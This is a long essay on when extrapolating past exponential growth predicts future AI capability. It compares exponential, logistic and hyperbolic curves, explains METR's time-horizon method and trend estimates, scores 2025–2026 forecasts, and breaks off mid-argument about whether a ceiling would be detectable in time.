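# Arguing from past exponential growth to future AI capability: when the argument holds and when it fails

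## Exponential growth and what it means for a curve to be self-similar

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often extrapolate from past growth. They fit a formula to a quantity that has risen quickly for some years, then extend the formula past the last data point. The quantity may be the computing power of AI chips, or it may be the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. The conclusions they can draw about future AI capability depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which they most often describe as exponential.

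A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Put differently, its increase at any moment is proportional to its size at that moment:

dx/dt = gx

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and g is the growth rate, which stays constant. The solution is

x(t) = x₀·e^(gt)

where x₀ is the size at the starting date and e is about 2.718. The doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double, equals ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.693 divided by the growth rate.

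Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means fast. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Computers have improved much faster. Felten takes Moore's law, the rule of thumb for their speed and capacity, to mean a doubling every 18 months. Fifty years at that pace is 33 doublings, or growth by a factor of roughly ten billion.

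In AI, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The growth rate g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 per year, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.92, or about 0.75 years (nine months). In 2023 the same quantity grew roughly sixfold, a doubling time of under five months. A single exponential therefore fits the record since 2024 tolerably well, but not the record since 2023.

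### Why an exponential has no knee

Suppose we slide an exponential curve sideways, so that we read off its value s years later than before. The formula gives

x(t + s) = x₀·e^(g(t+s)) = e^(gs)·x(t)

The factor e^(gs) does not depend on t. Sliding the curve in time therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying its height by a constant. Now take an observer who lives at date T and measures everything against the level of the day. For a moment u years away, in either direction, this observer finds

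x(T + u) / x(T) = e^(gu)

and T has dropped out. If the quantity doubles every year, an observer in 1950 and an observer in 2020 both find that it stood at half its present level a year ago and at about a thousandth of it ten years ago. Both can also expect a thousandfold increase over the next ten years, if the growth goes on. This is what it means for the curve to be self-similar: it has the same shape at every point once we adjust the scale. Among continuous curves only exponentials have this property under a shift in time.

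It follows that an exponential has no "knee", no point at which slow growth turns into fast growth, though people still see one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil emphasized the knee in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). A reader objected in a blog post, *Singularity is near* (2005), that the knee will always appear near the right edge of the chart, so people at any date will think it has just happened. The post cites the investor Steve Jurvetson's remark that anyone who replots the curve five years later will find that the knee has moved forward by five years.

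An exponential curve on a linear scale seems to take off near the end of the record because people usually set the top of the vertical axis at the latest value. The curve is at a tenth of that value 3.3 doubling times before the end, and everything earlier is squashed along the bottom. With a doubling time of nine months, the curve will seem to take off about two and a half years before the chart is drawn, whatever year that is.

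Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used self-similarity in a forecast. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) described technological progress as one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This describes an exponential accurately. But people on the same curve a century ago would have had the same steep view ahead, so the view is not evidence that the present is unusual. The description is also hard to square with the essay's opening, which declares that we are past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. A smooth exponential has no event horizon, so anyone who believes in one needs evidence other than the curve.

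An exponential does fix a time scale, namely the doubling time, which comes out the same whatever units we use. It fixes no special level. Nothing in a curve of computing capacity marks the height at which a machine matches a human researcher, and anyone who wants a date for that has to bring in the height from elsewhere. Given a target level M, the formula supplies the date:

t = (1/g)·ln(M / x₀)

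The time needed to reach M depends on the logarithm of M, so a large error in M changes the forecast relatively little. A forecaster who sets the target ten times too low will predict a date 3.3 doubling times too early, or two and a half years if the doubling time is nine months. This is one reason extrapolators can work without knowing exactly what their target requires. The reasoning fails if M is not a level of the measured quantity, or if growth stops before reaching M.

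### Two rival shapes

Growth that looks exponential for a while may belong to a curve of another kind. The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is

dx/dt = gx(1 − x/L)

where L is the ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced it in the nineteenth century as a correction to Thomas Malthus, who had treated population growth as exponential. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the correction in a footnote: Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the exponential equation and subtracts a quadratic term, which is tiny at first and later dominates. In a population the extra term stands for something like overcrowding. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate. At half the ceiling the rate has fallen by half, and this is the inflection point,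 where the curve stops steepening.

A logistic curve thus has a special level, and how much growth remains depends on an observer's position on the curve. Someone at 1% of the ceiling has a hundredfold increase to come, and someone at 50% has a doubling. A knee can also be meaningful on a logistic curve, because its position can be stated as a percentage of the ceiling. The physicist Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, defines the knee as the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, and *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) places it no higher than about 13% of the way to the ceiling.

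The other rival is hyperbolic growth:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with b greater than 0

If the growth rate is proportional to the quantity raised to the power b, then b = 0 gives exponential growth. When b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose b = 1 and the first doubling takes 50 years. The next takes 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings fits into 100 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity. In general, for b above zero, the solution is proportional to (T* − t)^(−1/b), where T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) shows how the starting size and the parameters of the equation determine T*.

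The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at almost the same rate. The exponential doubles every ten years, the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has b = 0.1, so it becomes infinite 144 years after the start.

| Years from start | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 | 26 |
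| 80 | 72 | 256 | 3,250 |
| 140 | 99 | 16,384 | about 2 quadrillion |

After ten years a careful observer could barely tell the three apart.

Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Hüsler and Sornette treat the special date as a sign that the system must change its behaviour before then, and Ord likewise takes such a model to hold only over a limited stretch, though that stretch may cover an enormous range of capability. The best-known case is from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population and got the date 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. But the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, finds that the formula agrees extraordinarily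 well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that early human population grew as a plain exponential, which works out to a doubling about every 1,400 years, and only later sped up.

People disagree about how common faster-than-exponential growth is. Felten wrote that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the population's annual growth rate had risen from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano is right about the long record, but Felten's claim holds better for the decades since 1950.

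Growth can also outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at any date. Growth is super-exponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is one kind, and Ord gives dx/dt = x·ln x as an example of another. In Ord's example, successive doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, whereas 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Evidence that doubling times are shrinking is therefore not by itself evidence that the curve reaches infinity at a particular date.

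### What a logarithmic axis does

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors rather than equal amounts, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. An exponential plotted on this axis is a straight line with slope g, because taking logarithms of its formula gives ln x = ln x₀ + gt. The supposed knee disappears because the slope is the same everywhere. A logistic curve starts as a nearly straight line, then bends over and levels off at its ceiling. A hyperbolic curve bends upwards and approaches the vertical as it nears the date at which it goes to infinity.

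David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses such charts to plot estimates of the world's economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, which is between 15 and 16 doublings. Under steady exponential growth, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the latest took 19. The record therefore bends far away from any straight line when output is on a logarithmic axis. Roodman then also plotted time logarithmically, as years remaining until 2047, and the points fell close to a straight line, as they should for hyperbolic growth. However, he got the date 2047 by fitting a model of this kind to the same data, so the line is straight partly because of how he chose the date.

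Even so, a short record may not be enough to determine the curve's shape. Hüsler and Sornette found that the hyperbolic formula fit world population clearly better than the exponential between 1850 and 1965, but they could not tell the two apart between 1970 and 2008. A logarithmic chart also makes big errors look small. If the chart spans Roodman's whole range, a forecast wrong by a factor of two is off from the true value by only about a fifteenth of the chart's height.

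### Two meanings of "a model from the 1500s"

People who argue about AI and past growth often ask how things would have looked from an earlier century, and some refer to "a model from the 1500s." That phrase can mean two quite different things.

Someone could fit a growth formula to data up to 1500, such as population or output, and extend it to see how close it comes to what happened later. The formula would contain only a few numbers. It might give a good figure for world output in 2019, but it wouldn't describe a steam engine.

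Or it can mean a language model trained on the texts of that era. A language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. By doing this repeatedly, it can produce text, including answers to questions and computer code.

Some language models are trained only on texts from before a chosen date, though none of those discussed here has a cutoff near the 1500s. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call them vintage models, a term they credit to the researcher Owain Evans. Their own model, talkie, was trained on nothing written after 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930 by measuring how well each predicts text from before and after its cutoff. The talkie base model does 41% worse on the later text, and a modern model with a 2023 cutoff does 42% worse.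 Later text may simply be harder to predict, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, uses a control model for comparison when interpreting such gaps.

A fitted formula and a vintage model can fail independently. The formula includes a growth rate but none of the knowledge that a vintage model has from the texts of its time. Self-similarity is a property of the formula, and a vintage model has no growth rate. The claim that a language model of the 1500s and one of today stand in the same position relative to their futures therefore needs a further premise about what a program can infer from the texts it has.

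People who argue from past growth hold four different views. Some would extend the curve, because they think a trend that has survived many changes of technique is the best guide to the next few doublings. Others expect the curve to flatten, because they think every real exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits AI time horizons with an S-shaped curve that levels off in the near future. A third group cites Roodman's long-run data to argue that the growth rate itself rises, so even a steady exponential may predict too little. The fourth view, the 1500s argument, is that a language model trained on text from the 1500s could not have reached modern knowledge, so a model trained on today's text cannot reach future knowledge.

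## The view that the curve should be extended

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, argued for extrapolation in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. Schrittwieser compared commentary on AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when case counts already pointed to a pandemic but most public figures still treated one as remote. In Schrittwieser's account, people see an AI system make mistakes at a task and conclude that it will never do the task well, although a few years earlier nobody expected it to attempt the task at all. Or they talk to two consecutive models, notice little difference, and decide that progress has stalled. Schrittwieser recommends extending the straight lines on the graphs, and predicts that this will produce better forecasts than those of most experts, including specialists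 in the field.

Kurzweil had argued similarly about hardware. He plotted the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys across five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and the curve kept rising as each technology reached its limits and another replaced it. (Kurzweil also thought that the growth rate was rising.) This persistence is the main reason for trusting a trend over an analysis of its parts. A forecaster who analyzes the parts separately has to guess how fast chips will improve, how much companies will spend and which training methods will work. The trend already reflects the combined effect of all of these, including failed approaches, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing what the next technique will be.

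The usual precedent is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the observation held for more than 50 years. It held in a looser form than the original, because Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975. A forecaster who kept the original rate would have correctly predicted exponential growth but greatly overestimated the density.

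People also judge compound growth poorly by eye. Suppose the length of task AI can manage doubles every seven months, and a new model comes out two and a half months after the last one. If the new model is exactly on trend, it can manage tasks 28% longer than its predecessor could, a difference few users would notice. Yet three years of growth at the same rate multiplies the length by 35. So we should expect two consecutive models to seem about equally good whether or not progress is slowing.

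People who announced slowdowns have a poor record so far. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, describes how Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, but publicly took it back after seeing what programmers were doing with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A sceptic might fairly warn against relying on such cases, because a trend ends only once, possibly after many false alarms, so we would also see a run of false alarms shortly before the real end. Twyman's post also illustrates why the growth has to end. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would equal the whole world's output in early 2028. Sensible extrapolators accept that such growth must end, and claim nothing about the distant future.

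### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the argument now relies on one chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The chart plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. The last seven are research engineering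 problems that take eight hours each. A computer can score every task.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. The paper uses more than 800 of these attempts, which add up to 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks outside the short set succeeded. METR had no usable attempts for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated the lengths themselves.

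Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted each run as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted this formula:

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ has the same S-shape as the logistic growth curve, but here it relates success to task length at a single moment, so it implies no ceiling on progress over time.

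The same formula gives horizons at other success rates, such as h·e^(−ln 4/β) when p is 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. If the gap is fivefold, a model whose 50% horizon is two hours should succeed at 12-minute tasks 88% of the time and at 20-hour tasks 12% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems usually finish much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for two hours. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed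 results on the rest.

The last step turns the horizons into a trend. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

ln h = a + b·(release date)

The doubling time, ln 2/b, was 207 days, a little under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers got the interval by redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and refitting. At 80% success the doubling time was nearly the same, 204 days. The two ends of the series provide a rough check. GPT-2 in 2019 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 had one of 110 minutes. That is 11.7 doublings in just over six years, or one about every six months, a little faster than the fitted line because o3 was above it.

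The slope is more certain than the individual horizons. If every human time in the data were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, ln h would rise by the same amount for every model, and b would not change. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the short ones.

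### From seven months to 3.6

In January 2026, METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. It expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although people had timed only five of those 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three oldest models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

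This complicates the claim that the slope is robust. A constant error in the human times doesn't affect the slope, but a change in the mix of tasks can, and this one did. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

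The choice of starting year matters even more. The same data give a doubling time of 6.5 months if the line begins in 2019, 4.3 months if it begins in 2023, and 2.9 months if it begins in 2024. Someone who follows the advice to extend the straight line still has to choose among these.

The table gives some of the 50% horizons. All but the last row come from Time Horizon 1.1 as METR first published it.

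| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

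The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was even less certain with the old task set. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a first estimate of four hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours that METR attributed to noise. It also reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had found only a four- to sixfold difference between the two horizons.

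Small choices in the analysis begin to matter for recent models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR on the Opus 4.6 estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." It concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. The chart puts that model's 80% horizon at about four hours. If the usual four- to sixfold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons applied, its 50% horizon would be between 16 and 24 hours, which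 is in the unreliable range.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), between the two recent rates from January. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and models did much worse where the work called for judgment. Growth on checkable tasks was still exponential. So the acceleration that Lee doubted in April seems to have been mostly real, at least for checkable tasks.

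### When would a month-long task arrive?

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They chose one month partly because a new employee often needs about that long to learn a job well enough to be useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up context as a person does. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they gave a 50% chance of reaching it in 2027 or even late 2026.

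The time needed to reach a target horizon is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target, multiplied by the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late November 2025. A horizon of a month is 31 times as long, which is five doublings away. Five doublings take 35 months at seven months each, ending in October 2028, or 18 months at 3.6 months each, ending in May 2027. The table repeats the calculation starting from Claude Opus 4.6, using METR's estimate and the two ends of its interval.

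| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at 7 months | Date at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | 5.0 | October 2028 | May 2027 |
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| Opus 4.6, low end, 5.3 hours | 5.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Opus 4.6, high end, 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | mid-2026 |

With the starting point fixed at Opus 4.5, changing only the growth rate moves the date by 17 months. A twofold error in the level shifts the date by one doubling time, so uncertainty about the level matters less when growth is fast, but it still matters. In the last row, a month-long horizon should have arrived by December 2026 at either rate.

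The date also depends on whose month of work we mean. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's human times resemble the contractors'. An estimate of when AI will do work that takes an experienced insider a month should therefore include another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the fast rate and 16 to 29 months at the slow one. Extrapolators are right that even large errors of this sort only delay the date, but a two-year delay still matters to someone planning around it.

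### How the forecasts fared

We can test the 2025 trend line on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that was not used to fit it. If we start from o3, which had a time horizon of two hours on the newer set of tasks in April 2025, the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days predicts 5.4 hours by February 2026. The faster rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models alone, one doubling every 143 days, predicts 8.4 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5.3. Both predictions were too low but inside METR's interval, the long-run one only just.

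Schrittwieser's essay made three predictions. By the middle of 2026, models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour workday. Before the end of 2026, at least one model would match human experts across many industries. By the end of 2027, models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

On METR's chart, the prediction about full days came true several months early, with Opus 4.6. At 80% success it didn't come true on time, if Claude Mythos Preview managed only about four hours. Results from ordinary work inside an AI company are weaker still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, well past the deadline, agents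 still failed at most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of the growth rate. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges and apply METR's formula, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's latest rate and faster than its first one. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on two data points for each month, but the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI in a separate, adjusted calculation, and finds about nine minutes at Google. Naam concludes that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening. That seems right at 80% success, but at 50%, growth on OpenAI's own tasks is close to what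 extrapolators expect, though from a lower level.

The prediction about experts is harder to score. Schrittwieser was referring to GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with that of experts in 44 occupations. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten the experts in most of those comparisons, so by that standard Schrittwieser was right a year early. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied a tougher standard by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None did them as well as Epoch expects of an employee. The claim holds for well-specified assignments but, as of December 2026, not for a whole job. The prediction for 2027 is still open.

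The forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a more exact forecast, and much sooner came to think it was too low. On 14 January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra, by then at METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours at the end of the year.

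Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. It was more telling that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the test's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Outside the test, agents had managed very well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

The January forecast went wrong because Cotra gave little weight to a faster trend she had seen in the data. From Opus 4.5, doubling every seven months leads to about 20 hours at the end of 2026, and doubling every 3.6 months leads to 68. The revised guess is close to the 96 hours we get by starting from Opus 4.6 and doubling every 3.6 months.

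The revision is less clearly an improvement than it seemed in February. The forecast was precise enough to score, but time horizons had become hard to measure by the end of the year. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived this from Anthropic's internal index of capability rather than measuring it on tasks. If the estimate refers to 50% success, the outcome is near the top of Cotra's original range and the revision overshot. If it refers to 80% success, the 50% horizon is probably above 100 hours and the revision was right.

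Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters thought this was high, but after Opus 4.6 Cotra thought it was about right. In OpenAI's autumn figures, people are still central to the research, which suggests that full automation will not happen this year. People had long relied on trends for reassurance that it was far off, but Cotra wrote in the post that for the first time there was no "solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon". That observation doesn't depend on whether full automation happens by the end of the year.

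### What the extrapolation assumes

Someone who extends the curve does not have to explain the trend, but does have to assume that its causes will together keep producing growth at a similar rate. That rate could change. Kwa and colleagues write, for example, that training models to act as agents and using AI to automate AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. A smooth record is some evidence that such changes tend to offset each other, but it is weaker evidence if one input, such as spending, grew throughout the record and cannot keep growing.

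Extrapolators also have to assume a shape for the curve. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. It rejects a logistic curve on the grounds that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that small changes in the early data lead to very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits a logistic curve anyway. METR is right that the ceiling is sensitive to the early data, but this counts against any confident claim about the ceiling, including that it is far away.

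The scale also has to keep its meaning as the numbers rise, and Cotra doubts that it will. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can split a project of several months into parts and work on them at the same time. Many long projects may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, by having some copies plan and others carry out the pieces. Its horizon, measured by the time one person would need alone, would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. Cotra expects this to work only in part, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large human team would need.

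Growth that was either slower or faster than predicted would be evidence against the view. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best model of November 2027 should have a horizon ten times that of the best model a year earlier. If it doubles every seven months, the horizon should be 3.3 times as long. A threefold rise would therefore refute the fast extrapolation but not the long-run one, and a rise of less than 50% would count heavily against both. One disappointing model would prove little, given intervals as wide as those for Opus 4.6. Several in a row would be stronger evidence, provided the test still had plenty of tasks that they failed. Doubling times that kept shrinking would also refute a steady exponential. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) now takes that possibility seriously, citing METR's finding that progress at Anthropic ran about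 twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra argues that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

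## The view that the curve will flatten

Many people accept METR's measurements and still expect the growth to level off long before superintelligence. They start from the fact that no physical process grows exponentially forever. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, gives the textbook example of bacteria, which multiply at a steady rate until they reach the side of the petri dish. Hartmann argues that anyone who predicts endless exponential growth has to assume there are no constraints, because a single one is enough to end it. The paper names five candidates: computing power, algorithms, training data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world.

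More computers would not obviously speed up science. An AI can learn Go by playing millions of simulated games, since the rules of the simulation are the rules of Go. Nobody can simulate a drug trial without already knowing most of what the trial would reveal. So an AI might produce hypotheses quickly and still have to wait for experiments to test them.

But we can't infer where a limit is from the fact that there is one. Hartmann expects AI to level off within a factor of ten of our own level of knowledge. In the comments on the essay, Thomas Larsen agrees that growth will follow an S-curve but expects it to top out far above human level. Larsen doubts that humans are near the limits of intelligence, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal. Hartmann replied that even a much more efficient AI would run out of existing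 knowledge to absorb, and would then have to produce new knowledge slowly. Hartmann also expected the slowdown "quite soon". But GPT-4, released two months before the essay, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had one about 200 times as long.

### A stack of S-curves

A second argument for flattening, which doesn't require a fixed limit, is that sustained exponential growth can depend on new technologies replacing old ones. A single technology typically improves quickly once engineers know how to work on it, then slows as it approaches the most it can do. If a new technology starts improving quickly whenever an old one levels off, the overall trend can look exponential for decades. Kurzweil's five generations of computing hardware fit this pattern, and the trend depended on a successor arriving each time.

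Suppose that a new AI technique arrives every two years, and that each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten and then yields no further gains. The horizon then grows tenfold every two years, doubling every 7.2 months, which is close to METR's long-run rate. If new techniques stop arriving, growth ends once the last one has produced its full tenfold gain. Until then, the chart would look the same whether or not another technique was coming.

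Extrapolators can accept all of this and reply that the trend already reflects how often new techniques arrive. That reply is good if many techniques have arrived. But language models may have had only two that matter since 2019: scaling up models and data, and then training models to reason before they answer. Two cases are very little evidence of how regularly new techniques arrive.

### Why the data cannot show the ceiling in time

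If a ceiling exists, we might hope to see the curve start to bend well before reaching it. The logistic equation shows why we probably won't. While x is tiny compared with the ceiling L, the curve follows an exponential, E(t) = C·e^(gt). We can compare the two at any later time by working with the reciprocal, u = 1/x. The logistic equation dx/dt = gx(1 − x/L) becomes

du/dt = −g(u − 1/L)

so the difference between 1/x and 1/L shrinks exponentially, and it equals 1/E. Therefore

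1/x = 1/E + 1/L

Multiplying by x and rearranging gives

(E − x)/E = x/L

A logistic curve falls short of its matching exponential by a proportion exactly equal to the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling the curve is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below, which is only a factor of two.

The table also shows how the current doubling time lengthens. The last column assumes an original doubling time of seven months.

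| Fraction of ceiling reached | Level compared with the exponential | Current doubling time | Months from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months | 46 before |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months | 22 before |
| 25% | 75% | 9.3 months | 11 before |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 35 months | 14 after |

METR's measurements are too coarse to detect most of this slowdown. METR says in a research note on its statistical methods that its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 3.6 hours, with an upper limit of 8.0. If GPT-5 had been at half the ceiling, the exponential that matches the curve's early growth would have stood at 7.2 hours, still inside the interval. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit was 5.5 times the central estimate. Even if that model had been at four-fifths of a ceiling, the exponential would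 have been five times the estimate, also inside the interval.

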